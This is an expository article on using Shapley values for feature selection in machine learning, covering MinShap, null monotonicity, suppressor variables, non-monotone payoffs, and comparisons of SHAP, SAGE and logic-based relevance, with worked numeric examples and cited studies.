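If a feature becomes redundant once *b* particular features are present, a random order places it after all of them with probability 1/(*b* + 1). With *b* = 8, the chance that none of 50 random orders does this is only about 0.3%. But each extra order also gives a useful feature another chance to fall below the threshold. If a useful feature stays above the threshold in 99% of orders, and the orders are independent tests, it passes all 50 only about 60% of the time.

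### The reported results

Zheng and Raskutti tested MinShap on four simulated models with 20 features and 3,000 examples, repeating each simulation 100 times. They made the predictions with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. One competing method, LOCO, tests how much performance drops when each feature is removed. Another, GCM, predicts both the target and a feature from the other features, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated.

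MinShap identified the relevant features more accurately than LOCO, which kept too many irrelevant ones, and GCM, which missed too many relevant ones. Its selections were also more consistent. On a scale where 1 means every repetition selected the same features, MinShap scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and LOCO between 0.67 and 0.74. Much of this advantage over LOCO came from repeated testing. When Zheng and Raskutti ran LOCO on many random halves of the data and kept only the features selected at least 80% of the time, its accuracy and consistency were close to MinShap's on three of the four models, though it took much longer.

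On real data, MinShap usually kept fewer features but predicted slightly worse. The table gives the squared error on held-out data, with the number of selected features in brackets.

| Data and model | MinShap | LOCO | GCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality, XGBoost | 0.4045 (4) | 0.4027 (4) | 0.4039 (6) |
| Wine quality, random forest | 0.4288 (3) | 0.4285 (3) | 0.4244 (8) |
| California housing, XGBoost | 0.3281 (4) | 0.3262 (7) | 0.3257 (7) |
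| California housing, random forest | 0.3456 (3) | 0.3204 (7) | 0.3162 (7) |
| Diabetes, XGBoost | 3455 (2) | 3311 (4) | 3228 (4) |
| Diabetes, random forest | 3708 (2) | 3438 (2) | 3294 (6) |

MinShap had the highest error of the three methods in every row. Most of the differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The exception is the random forest on the housing data, where MinShap's error exceeded the others' by more than three times the reported standard error. The features it left out there, including average household size and house age, probably helped predict prices. The choice between three features with that error and seven with a lower one depends on how difficult the extra features are to collect and use.

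Zheng and Raskutti also report that MinShap misses many relevant features when examples are few or a large share of the features are relevant. LOCO and GCM did better in small samples. They propose requiring that most of a feature's contributions, rather than all of them, be clearly positive, and choosing the exact proportion on separate data.

### Null monotonicity

More data would not make MinShap reliable in every case, because the method depends on the condition that the secret holder violated. Zheng and Raskutti call this condition null monotonicity. It requires that a feature that adds nothing to a coalition still adds nothing when that coalition grows. If the condition holds, a feature with a score of zero also adds nothing to the set of all other features, so removing it is harmless. Otherwise, the feature may score zero only because a coalition lacks its partner.

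They justify the condition with two assumptions about causes. The first is that the target does not cause any feature. The second, called faithfulness, is that variables are independent only when the causal diagram implies it, never because effects happen to cancel out. They argue that a new feature could make a previously useless one informative only if the new feature were a collider, meaning a common effect, of the useless feature and the target. The first assumption rules out such a collider.

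The usual diagram of a suppressor variable has this forbidden structure. In Wilming and colleagues' version, the target and the suppressor both influence another feature, X1. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* points out that the suppressor is independent of the target but becomes dependent on it once X1 is known. Zheng and Raskutti exclude this case by assuming that the target causes nothing, which they consider standard because machine learning treats the target as a function of the features. But a model can also predict a cause from its effects, as medical diagnosis often does in cases like the earlier example of diabetes and blood glucose.

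### A useful feature with a score of zero

Even if the target causes none of the features, the condition can fail when a common cause is missing from the data. Suppose the severity of an infection, which nobody measures directly, determines how long a patient stays in hospital. A laboratory reading, X1, equals the severity plus interference from another substance, and a second test, X2, measures that interference. The model predicts the length of stay, which comes after both tests and affects neither.

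The arithmetic is the same as for the earlier suppressor with a noise variance of 9. X2 has an R² of 0 alone but raises R² from 0.1 to 1 when it is added to X1. MinShap discards X2 because its smallest contribution is 0 and keeps X1 because its smallest contribution is 0.1, so the selected model has an R² of 0.1 instead of 1. The Shapley values, 0.55 for X1 and 0.45 for X2, give no reason to discard either test.

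Adding independent noise to both tests and to the length of stay would reduce the benefit of combining the tests, but X2 alone would still explain nothing, so the zero isn't a coincidence that faithfulness would rule out. The proof omits this case because it covers only colliders with an arrow from the target. X1 is a collider with arrows from the interference and the severity, and the severity connects it to the length of stay.

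If the hospital could measure severity and include it as a third feature, X2 would still add nothing alone and a lot alongside X1, but it would add nothing once severity was also present. Null monotonicity would still fail, because X2's contribution goes from zero to positive and back to zero, but discarding X2 would now be correct. In general, when the target has no effects and the data include every common cause, only the target's direct causes have a positive removal loss. Under faithfulness, each direct cause adds something to every coalition, so MinShap keeps the right features even though null monotonicity, the condition behind it, can fail.

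Faithfulness is also a strong assumption. It excludes exclusive-or, where each bit causes the outcome but adds nothing alone, so MinShap would discard both. Zheng and Raskutti acknowledge that interactions can violate null monotonicity, but their simulations include few severe cases. In two of the four models, every pair of features that matters only through a product has a correlation of 0.5 or 0.9, which makes each feature informative alone. For example, if two standardized features have a correlation of 0.5 and the value of one is known, their expected product is half the square of that value. If the features were independent, each would add nothing alone and MinShap would reject both.

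The hospital's second test, X2, would still fail the relaxed version of the test, at least with the proportions of 70% to 100% that Zheng and Raskutti use in several experiments, because X2 contributes nothing in the half of all orders where it comes before X1.

How often this matters in practice is uncertain. Haufe and colleagues say that suppressors are widespread in real data and suggest lighting and weather as likely examples in image classification, but *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* notes that the effect of suppressors on explanations is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields. An analyst can check a selection by retraining the model without any of the features that MinShap rejected. In the hospital example, R² would fall from 1 to 0.1, which would reveal the mistake. If S or the stand-in C were the only rejected feature,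 performance would stay the same.

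## When adding features lowers the payoff

In the small games so far, adding a feature to a coalition sometimes left the payoff unchanged but never lowered it. Such payoffs are called monotone. Many payoffs that analysts use in practice are not monotone, and a feature can then have the highest Shapley value even though the full model would perform better without it.

### Why an extra feature can do harm

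An extra feature can't make an ideal predictor worse, because the predictor can ignore it. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) states that removing a feature can't reduce the lowest error that any model could reach with unlimited data. Training error can behave the same way. Tripathi and colleagues prove that their payoff, the reduction in a linear classifier's training error, is monotone, meaning that adding a feature never lowers it. Shida and colleagues assume that adding a feature never raises their regression loss, since a model can ignore an unhelpful feature.

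Performance on new data has no such guarantee. A model trained on few examples can't tell which features to ignore, so it also learns patterns that arose by chance. For ordinary linear regression, the cost has an exact formula. With n training examples, p features, and normally distributed variables whose means are known to be zero, the expected squared error on new data is:

σ² × (n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

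Here σ² is the variance that the p features leave unexplained. Each new feature increases the fraction, so it helps only if it removes more than 1/(n − p − 1) of the unexplained variance. With 21 examples and nine features already in the model, a tenth feature must remove more than 1/11, or about 9%. With 1,001 examples, it needs to remove only about 0.1%.

*The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) uses the terms "peaking phenomenon" and "Hughes phenomenon" for the decline in performance caused by adding features. According to *Supervised Classification* (2017), this decline generally starts at fewer features when the classifier is more complex, and at more features when there is more training data.

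*Meta-Learning for Classifier Selection in Image Datasets* (2026) describes a model that predicts how well different classifiers will do on a set of images. The predicted ranking was 81.56% accurate with 12 features, 87.60% with 22, and 86.15% with all 38. The researchers chose 22 features to match an earlier study, so the gain over the full model doesn't come from trying many sizes and reporting the best.

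A small drop in performance after adding features can be due to chance in how the data was split. In *Smart Compaction* (2026), which predicts when a database table needs reorganizing, R² was 0.990 with three features and 0.985 with ten. The paper attributes the drop to mild overfitting. Yet over 50 random splits, the average R² was 0.023 higher with all 17 features than with only two.

Whether extra features lower accuracy also depends on the type of model. Tripathi and colleagues used heart-disease data to train a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which classifies patients by their similarity to others. It was 64% accurate with all 13 features and 84% with the three their method selected. The kernel measures similarity across all the features at once, so the classifier can't simply ignore an irrelevant one. A linear version did slightly better with all 13 features (84%) than with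 three (81%).

Whether adding features lowers performance can also depend on the performance measure. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* reports the accuracy of logistic regressions with 3 to 30 features. Accuracy fell from 94.6% with five features to 93.8% with 15, then rose to 97.4% with all 30. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well a model separates the two classes across all cut-offs, did not fall at any of the sizes tested.

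A dip like this can cause a binary search to select too many features. *ESSI* (2026) uses a binary search that assumes accuracy never falls as features are added, and keeps a log so that users can check the assumption. On the breast-cancer figures, a binary search for an accuracy of at least 94.5% would try ten features first, get 94.4%, and then test only larger models. It would select 20 features, although five are enough.

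With plenty of data, more features usually help. In *The impact of feature combinations on machine learning models*, Stenwig, Salvo Rossi and colleagues (2025) predicted deaths in hospital from the records of 73,210 intensive-care patients. Models with ten features had an average AUC of 0.811, and models with 41 had 0.855.

Some newer models also cope better with irrelevant features. TabPFN is pretrained on many tables and makes predictions from a few labelled examples without further training. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) found that its AUC stayed high and stable as the number of random columns grew. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that tree-based methods are more likely to pick up spurious interactions when features far outnumber examples.

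Even TabPFN can lose accuracy from added features when labels are very scarce. Yao and Duran-Frigola (2026), in *Feature Selection for Tabular Foundation Models*, used it to predict properties of molecules and measured the effect of individual added columns by removing them. With 16 labelled molecules, keeping the tested column lowered AUC by 0.33 points on average. With 32, 64 and 128, the average effects were +0.11, +0.18 and −0.06 points. But expanding the input from 11 columns to 527 raised AUC by 3.48 points even with 16 labels, so the number of columns alone does not determine whether adding them lowers AUC.

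### Sharing out less than the best payoff

The efficiency axiom requires the Shapley values to add up to the full model's payoff, even if no one would choose that model. In the image example, the values of the 38 features would add up to 1.45 points less than the payoff of the 22-feature model. Fryer and colleagues object that efficiency treats the full model as the final outcome, when the purpose of feature selection is to find a better model.

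Three features are enough to show the effect:

| Features in the model | Payoff |
|---|---|
| A | 9 |
| B or C | 5 |
| A with B or C | 9 |
| B and C | 10 |
| A, B and C | 8 |

The contributions at each size give the Shapley values:

| | Size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | −2 | 11/3 |
| B or C | 5 | 2.5 | −1 | 13/6 |

The Shapley values add up to 8, the payoff of the full model. A ranks first, but removing it leaves B and C with a payoff of 10. Selecting the two highest-ranked features keeps A with either B or C, which gives a payoff of 9 instead of 10. Keeping only A also gives 9, so the second feature adds nothing.

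Top-2 selection would fail even without the drop to 8. If the full model had a payoff of 10, the payoff would be monotone and each Shapley value would be 2/3 higher, so the ranking would be the same. Much as in the secret-holder game, A outranks B because its payoff is 4 higher when each is alone and only 1 lower when each is paired with C. The drop makes A, the top-ranked feature, harmful to the full model, whereas with a full payoff of 10 it would only be redundant.

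Tripathi and colleagues met this problem when they used kernels in the payoff itself. The payoff was no longer monotone, and the selected features varied between trials. They concluded that using the Shapley value was not justified, because it implicitly assumes that all players will join together. The axioms and the formula still work for any payoff function, monotone or not, but here they divide the payoff of a coalition that players would do better to leave.

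### A fixed charge for each feature

Some payoffs fall because the analyst subtracts a penalty for each feature. Fryer and colleagues give two common examples, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC). Both start from the log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits its training data, and penalize each parameter. In units of log-likelihood, the penalty per parameter is 1 for AIC and half the natural logarithm of the number of examples for BIC, or about 3.45 with 1,000 examples.

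A penalty of c per feature changes the payoff from v(S) to v(S) − c × |S|. The second term is an additive payoff in which every feature contributes −c, regardless of which other features are in the model. By the additivity axiom, each Shapley value therefore falls by c and the ranking stays the same. If each feature adds one parameter, Shapley values based on AIC, BIC or the plain log-likelihood rank the features identically. The ranking can change if the penalties differ, for example when a categorical feature with five levels adds four parameters.

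The A, B, C example could have arisen from such a charge. Adding back 2 per feature gives payoffs of 11 for A, 7 for B or C, 13 for A with either of them, and 14 for B and C with or without A. A then substitutes for B and C but is redundant once both are present. The Shapley values are 17/3 for A and 25/6 for B and C, each 2 higher than before. With the charge, adding A to B and C lowers the payoff by 2, but A still has the highest Shapley value.

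Adjusted R² also penalizes extra features, but not by a fixed amount:

adjusted R² = R² − (1 − R²) × p / (n − p − 1)

With 21 examples, a model with five features and an R² of 0.55 has an adjusted R² of 0.40. If adding five more features raises R² to 0.60, adjusted R² falls to 0.20.

This penalty can change the ranking. The adjustment multiplies the difference in R² between two models with p features each by (n − 1)/(n − p − 1), so it enlarges differences between larger models more. In the secret-holder regression with three copies of the noisy column, ordinary R² ranks the copies above the suppressor. If the sample R² values match the theoretical ones, adjusted R² puts the suppressor first when there are 12 examples or fewer.

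A fixed charge per feature can change which features are selected by a rule that keeps every feature with a positive Shapley value. The rule is right for an additive payoff, where a feature is worth keeping only if its fixed contribution exceeds the charge, but it can fail for other payoffs. In the taxicab game, the fare depends only on who travels furthest, and the Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6 before any charge. Player 3 alone is the best choice in every row below.

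| Charge per player | Shapley values | Players with positive values | Their payoff | Payoff of player 3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, 2.5, 5.5 | 1, 2 and 3 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| 2 | −1, 1, 4 | 2 and 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | −3, −1, 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | −6, −4, −1 | none | 0 | 3 |

With a charge of 2, the rule keeps player 2, who adds nothing to the fare. With a charge of 7, the rule rejects player 3, who would still earn a profit of 3. Player 3's Shapley value is below the charge because the other two players share the credit for a fare that player 3 can earn alone.

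Tripathi and colleagues' cut-off equals the baseline error divided by the number of features, so it falls as columns are added to the dataset. If the baseline error were 12 in the taxicab game, the cut-off would be 4 and only player 3 would pass. Adding three columns that contribute nothing would lower the cut-off to 2 without changing the original players' Shapley values, so player 2 would pass as well.

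### What negative and zero values mean

A feature with a negative Shapley value must lower the payoff of at least one coalition, because the value is an average of the changes in payoff when the feature joins. The best subset may still include that feature. In the secret-holder game with a charge of 2.5 per player, the secret holder's value is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. The secret holder lowers the payoff by 2.5 when joining the empty coalition and raises it by 0.5 on average at each of the other coalition sizes. The best subset consists of the secret holder and one other player, for a payoff of 5. Keeping only the two players with positive values gives a payoff of 2.

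Nor does a positive value prove that a feature is harmless in the full model, as A's first place shows.

A value of zero is just as ambiguous. Under a monotone payoff, it means that the feature never adds anything, since contributions that are never negative can average zero only if they are all zero. Under other payoffs, gains at some sizes can cancel losses at others:

| | Size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 | Shapley value | In a best subset? |
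|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxicab player 1, charge of 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | no |
| Secret holder, charge of 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |

An analyst who discards every feature with a Shapley value of zero would correctly drop the taxicab player but also wrongly drop the secret holder. Shapley values alone can't distinguish the two, so the analyst would need to look at their contributions at each coalition size.

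The sign of a Shapley value near zero can also depend on which orders of adding features are included in the average. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) divides a cancer model's performance score of 0.747 among groups of features. Tumour site receives +0.004 when all orders are averaged, and −0.006 when only orders that place genes before the state of the disease are averaged. Neither number is good evidence that recording tumour site helps or hurts performance.

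For payoffs between 0 and 1, *Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives −(n − 1)/n as the lower limit of a feature's Shapley value, where n is the number of features. A feature reaches this limit if every model that includes it scores 0 and every other model with at least one feature scores 1. With three features, its value is −2/3 and the other two have values of 1/3 each. In practice, contributions to accuracy tend to be only slightly negative, according to the same work.

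Some researchers change the calculation to avoid negative numbers. *Shapley Decomposition of R-Squared in Machine Learning Models* (2019) sets a feature's share to zero if removing the feature improves predictions, which hides the harm the feature does. Liu's *Absolute Shapley Value* (2020) compared three ways to treat a negative marginal contribution: keep it, replace it with zero, or drop the minus sign. Dropping the sign gave the best measure of importance in a test that scored training examples, rather than features, from a small dataset of iris flowers.

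Dropping the signs of the marginal contributions may suit an analyst who wants to know which examples influence a model most, but it raises the scores of harmful features. In the A, B, C example, it raises A's score from 3.67 to 5, but B's only from 2.17 to 2.83. A's lead grows because A harms the full model more than B does.

Removal losses need the same caution. In the A, B, C example, all three are negative, since removing A raises the payoff by 2 and removing B or C raises it by 1. But removing all three features leaves a payoff of zero. *Clairvoyant* (2026), which schedules requests to a language model, reports a similar result on real data. Removing one feature improved ranking accuracy by an average of 0.78 points across three datasets, and removing another improved it by 1.07. Removing both along with a third harmful feature lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, which is within measurement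 noise.

A feature can also look harmful only because it takes another's place. In Stenwig and colleagues' experiment, every model had ten features, and those that included urine output had a lower AUC on average than those without it. Including urine output meant leaving out another feature, often a more useful one, so the comparison doesn't show that adding urine output to an existing model would lower its AUC.

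### Finding the best subset first

Fryer and colleagues suggest that it may be better to estimate the best subset of features first, then compute Shapley values. They add that feature selection is then no longer needed. An exact Shapley calculation reveals the best subset anyway.

The Shapley value can still divide the credit within the chosen model. In the A, B, C example, an analyst who finds that B and C are the best subset can recalculate the values with only those two. Each gets 5, and the values add up to the best payoff of 10. These values describe the chosen model, but they were not used to choose it.

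With many features, trying every subset is impossible, and partial searches are slow. In *SelectArena*, Schäfer, Matus and colleagues (2026) compared 15 selection methods, none of which used Shapley values, on 71 real datasets, with a limit of one hour per selection. Methods that searched by repeatedly retraining a model were the slowest and performed poorly. Backward elimination, which removes features one at a time, failed to finish in up to 47% of runs, and the software then completed the selection at random. This is evidence that these searches take too long, but weak evidence that they choose badly when they finish. An F-test, which scores each feature alone in a fraction of the time, ranked among the top four for predictive performance.

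Even when a search finishes, the best subset's score can overstate its accuracy. Suppose 1,000 subsets all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the analyst scores each on 100 test cases. If the subsets' errors were independent, the best score would typically be about 92% by luck alone. Real subsets share features and test cases, so the overstatement is usually smaller, but the analyst still needs fresh data to measure the best subset's accuracy.

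## Shares of a prediction and shares of performance

Many analysts use SHAP to avoid retraining a model on every subset of features, since it needs only one trained model. SHAP divides the model's output among the features instead of dividing its performance. A feature can change the output a great deal without making it any more accurate.

### Three payoffs

SHAP explains one prediction at a time. Most models can't run with missing inputs, so to evaluate a subset of features, SHAP keeps the actual values of those features and takes values for the others from a reference case, or baseline (Herren and Hahn, 2022, *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*). The subset's payoff is the model's output for this artificial input.

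Suppose a model multiplies two features. Their values are 3 and 2, and their baseline values are both 1. The model outputs 1 at the baseline, 3 with only the first feature's actual value, 2 with only the second's, and 6 with both. The SHAP values are therefore 3 and 2, which add up to the 5 by which the prediction exceeds the baseline output. If both baseline values were 0, the SHAP values would both be 3, so even the ranking can depend on the baseline. Analysts commonly average over many baselines.

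SAGE also keeps the trained model fixed, but it compares the model's predictions with the true outcomes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee's *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* defines the payoff of a subset of features as how much lower the model's average loss is when it is given only those features than when it always gives its average prediction. The loss is a measure of error, such as squared error.

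Retraining replaces the fixed model with a new one for each subset, as in most of the earlier examples.

| | Model | Payoff of a subset | Uses the true outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | one, fixed | output for one input | no |
| SAGE | one, fixed | reduction in average loss | yes |
| Retraining | a new one for each subset | performance of the new model | yes |

### From single predictions to a ranking

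A SHAP value applies to one prediction, so ranking features across a dataset requires combining values from many predictions. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, which ranks features by their mean absolute SHAP value, the average of a feature's absolute SHAP values over all test examples.

Without the absolute values, positive and negative effects would cancel. If SHAP averages over withheld features using their distribution given the known ones, each feature's signed values average exactly zero across the population.

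For a single input, the SHAP values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, but mean absolute SHAP values don't generally add up to any prediction or level of performance. Covert and colleagues compare a range of importance measures and classify mean absolute SHAP values as unrelated to gains in performance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that even with SAGE, which measures performance, using the scores to select features is a separate modelling decision.

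### A feature that only adds error

Suppose the target is X1 plus noise, but the fitted model is X1 + X2. X1 and X2 are independent of each other and of the noise, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The model has overfitted by giving X2, a useless feature, the same weight as X1.

For any input, the SHAP values are the values of X1 and X2, because each feature moves the prediction by its own value. The average absolute value of a standard normal variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so both features have a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.80.

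SAGE gives a different answer. If the noise has variance σ², the model with no features predicts 0 and has an average squared error of 1 + σ². Knowing only X1 reduces the error to σ², while knowing only X2 raises it to 2 + σ². Knowing both returns it to 1 + σ². The payoffs, which are the reductions in error, are therefore 1 for X1, −1 for X2 and 0 for the pair. The pair's payoff is the sum of the individual payoffs, so the SAGE values are also 1 and −1.

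| | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Share of the reduction in squared error (SAGE) | +1 | −1 |
| Share with ideal retraining | 1 | 0 |

Retraining gives X2 a share of 0 because a well-trained model would ignore it. SAGE measures how much X2 harms this particular model, while retraining measures what X2 could add to a better one. SHAP can't distinguish X2 from X1 because it doesn't use the true outcomes, so shuffling them after training would leave every SHAP value unchanged.

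If the model gave X2 a smaller weight of 0.2, X2 would do less harm, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.16 and a SAGE value of −0.04. SHAP values can also be misleading when a model gives too much weight to a useful feature. If the model were 2 × X1, the mean absolute SHAP value of X1 would double to 1.60, but its SAGE value would fall to 0, because the model would have the same average squared error as always predicting 0.

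### SHAP and SAGE on redundant features

Fryer and colleagues tested both scores on Ma and Tourani's two examples, in which a redundant feature has the highest Shapley value for performance. In the first, the redundant feature, S, is a noisy sum of the target's three causes, A, B and C. In the second, the redundant feature, C, carries imperfect information about A and B, which predict the target only in combination. For each example, they simulated a million data points and trained an XGBoost model.

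| | Redundant feature | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy sum, mean absolute SHAP value | 1.4 | 1.1 each |
| Noisy sum, SAGE | 1 | 4 each |
| Stand-in, mean absolute SHAP value | 1.43 | 0.50 and 0.40 |
| Stand-in, SAGE | 0.0003 | 0.0797 and 0.0787 |

Selecting the top three features in the first example, or the top two in the second, gives the best set when the features are ranked by SAGE but not when they are ranked by SHAP. SAGE also did well when Fryer and colleagues varied the error rate of the stand-in from 5% to 95%, although it didn't rank the secret holder first in their other simulation.

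The Shapley values for retrained models measure performance, as SAGE does, but they rank the redundant features first. So measuring performance is not enough to explain why SAGE succeeded.

### Why SAGE ranked them last

By definition, SAGE averages the model's predictions over the likely values of the withheld features, given the values of the others. In the noisy-sum example, an ideal model predicts A + B + C and ignores S. If every feature except S is withheld and S is 4, the averaged prediction should still be 3, because a high S suggests high values of A, B and C. S therefore receives credit even though the model doesn't use it.

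With an ideal model and squared error, this definition gives the same payoffs as retraining. Fryer and colleagues gave every cause and noise term a variance of 4, so the target's variance is 16. Multiplying the earlier Shapley shares of R² by 16 gives SAGE values of about 4.1 for S and 2.6 for each cause, so S should rank first, as it does with retraining.

In practice, SAGE values are usually approximated. Covert and colleagues draw the withheld features independently of the known ones, which is easier than modelling how they depend on each other. Knowing S then gives no information about A, B and C, so S gets 0 and each cause gets 4. These values are close to the reported 1 and 4, and far from 4.1 and 2.6.

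A small departure from the ideal model accounts for the remaining difference. If the model were 0.9 × (A + B + C) + 0.1 × S, independent sampling would give S a SAGE value of 1.16 and each cause 3.6, which round to the reported figures. This model's squared error is only 0.04 higher than the ideal model's.

The second example gives the same result. The reported SAGE values add up to 0.159, and an ideal model reduces squared error by about the same amount, 0.161, so the loss was probably squared error.

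| SAGE values for an ideal model | Noisy sum: S | Noisy sum: each cause | Stand-in: C | Stand-in: A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely values given the known features | 4.1 | 2.6 | 0.079 | 0.041 |
| Independent sampling | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.081 |
| Reported | 1 | 4 | 0.0003 | 0.080 and 0.079 |

SHAP's poor results also seem to depend on how it withheld features, which Fryer and colleagues do not specify. For an ideal model of the noisy sum, sampling the withheld features independently of the known ones would give mean absolute SHAP values of 0 for S and 1.6 for each cause, which would rank the features correctly for selecting three. Sampling values that are likely given the known features would instead give 1.21 for S and 1.15 for each cause, much closer to the reported 1.4 and 1.1.

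A linear model that relied heavily on S could have produced the reported SHAP values under independent sampling, with weights of about 0.44 on S and 0.69 on each cause. But its SAGE values under independent sampling would be about 3.8 for S and 2.4 for each cause, not the reported 1 and 4. If both sets of scores came from the same model, the two methods probably withheld features differently. The contrast between the scores is therefore weak evidence that measuring loss instead of output corrects the ranking.

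### What independent sampling measures

In *Supplementary Materials for Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) acknowledge that independent sampling changes the underlying game. The scores then depend more on how the model works and less on what information each feature contains. A feature that the model ignores always scores zero. For example, if a model uses postcode but ignores race, race scores zero even if the two are correlated. *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on an R package for measuring feature importance, calls this version marginal SAGE.

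It can be appropriate to give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* gives an example in which the target is Z × W plus noise, where Z and W are independent standard normals. A third feature, Q, is a proxy for Z that adds nothing once Z and W are known. If Q has a correlation of 0.9 with Z, the Shapley values for an ideal model are about 0.23 for Z, 0.64 for W and 0.14 for Q. Q receives credit because it helps predict the target when W is known but Z isn't. The paper describes this as appropriate for sharing credit among correlated measurements, but recommends removal loss for deciding whether to collect another measurement.

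Independent sampling has its own problem with correlated features, because models that make identical predictions can receive different scores. Suppose the target has a variance of 12 and two identical columns of the dataset both contain it. A model could predict the target perfectly by using either column, averaging them, or subtracting the second from twice the first.

| Model | SAGE value of first column | SAGE value of second column |
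|---|---|---|
| First column only | 12 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 6 | 6 |
| Twice the first minus the second | 24 | −12 |

The last row looks strange because independent sampling gives the two columns different values, which never happens in real data, so the model was never trained on such cases. Averaging over the likely values instead would give each column 6 under all three models, since each column determines the other.

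A SAGE value of zero doesn't show that a feature is safe to remove, either. In the suppressor example, X1 is a signal with variance 1 plus noise with variance 9, X2 is the noise, and the best model is X1 − X2. When only X1 is known, independent sampling gives a prediction of X1, which has a squared error of 9. Always predicting the average has an error of only 1, so the payoff of X1 alone is −8. The payoff of X2 alone is −9, and the payoff of the pair is 1. The SAGE values are therefore 1 for X1 and 0 for X2, even though the best model uses X2 to remove the noise.

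S also gets a value of 0 for an ideal model under independent sampling, and removing S does not reduce performance after retraining. Removing X2, however, lowers the explained variance from 1 to 0.1. This version of SAGE would lead an analyst to discard both features, which is right for S but wrong for X2.

### Features that are irrelevant to a prediction

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva object to SHAP's payoff for a different reason. They argue that even exact Shapley values can rank a feature first when it is irrelevant to the prediction being explained.

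*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses logic to define relevance. It considers sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and keeps only the minimal sets, from which no feature can be dropped without losing the guarantee. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

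*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives a four-feature example that is equivalent to a machine with a switch and three buttons. The machine outputs 1 if the switch is on and exactly one button is pressed, and 0 otherwise. When the switch is on and no button is pressed, the output is 0. Knowing that all three buttons are unpressed is enough to guarantee this output, but knowing about only two of them is not. The three buttons are the only minimal set of features that guarantees the output, so the switch is irrelevant to it.

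To calculate the Shapley values, we treat each unknown feature as equally likely to be in either state. The payoff is the average output given the known features.

| Buttons known to be unpressed | Average output, switch unknown | Average output, switch known to be on | Change due to the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

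The switch's Shapley value is the average of the last column, about 0.17. Each button has a value of about −0.12, so the irrelevant switch has the largest absolute value.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features. An irrelevant feature ranked first for at least one input in 1.9% of the functions, but this happened in only 1,664 of about 1.05 million combinations of function and input, or 0.16%. The milder problem of an irrelevant feature outranking a relevant one was more common, occurring for at least one input in 62% of the functions. Huang and Marques-Silva later proved that, for any number of features from four upwards, there are functions in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value.

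A relevant feature can also have a Shapley value of zero. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) give a three-feature classifier that outputs the second feature if the first is 1, and the third feature if the first is 0. When all three are 1, the first feature has a Shapley value of zero. It is still relevant, because the first two features together guarantee an output of 1 and neither does so alone.

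The same paper compared exact Shapley values with estimates from the SHAP software. The two feature rankings were identical for only 113 of 3,200 inputs across six datasets, so a SHAP ranking may also contain estimation errors.

### Replies to the objection

The signs of Shapley values do not always separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. Marques-Silva and Huang found that in 11.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one of the same sign for at least one input. The signs do separate them in the switch example, where the switch's positive value pushes the output towards 1 and the buttons' negative values push it towards 0. Someone asking why the output is 0 could therefore look only at the negative values and find the three buttons. Marques-Silva and Huang respond that the switch plays no part in changing the prediction either.

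Another reply is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. Learning that the switch is on doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, and the Shapley value correctly reflects this change. Relevance depends only on whether known values guarantee the prediction, so changes in probability do not affect it.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) consider this objection in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* and maintain that irrelevant features should still score zero. In support, they show that if someone changes as few features as possible to get a different output, none of those features is irrelevant. In the example, pressing one button is enough, and the switch can stay on.

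Their argument is persuasive for someone who wants to know what would guarantee or change one prediction. It is a weaker objection to using the feature in a model, because a feature that is irrelevant to one prediction can be essential to others. If the switch is on and one button is pressed, turning the switch off changes the output from 1 to 0. A model with all four features is right on all 16 inputs, while the best model without the switch is right on 81% of them, no better than always predicting 0.

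Huang and Marques-Silva suggest an alternative score based on the logical approach. It counts how often a feature appears in the minimal sets, giving more weight to smaller sets. The switch would score zero for the input with no buttons pressed. They note that there can be exponentially many sets to list, which makes the score hard to compute for complex models.

### SHAP rankings after retraining

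Recent studies have checked SHAP rankings by training models on the features they select. *ITU-DESC* (2026) predicts dementia in the UK Biobank, a large health study, adding 38 features to the model in order of their mean absolute SHAP values. The AUC was highest, at 0.856, with 35 features, but every model with at least 21 came within 0.007 of that. The ranking could therefore shorten the list considerably, although this doesn't show that it found the best 21 features. Many health measures are correlated, so another selection could perform just as well.

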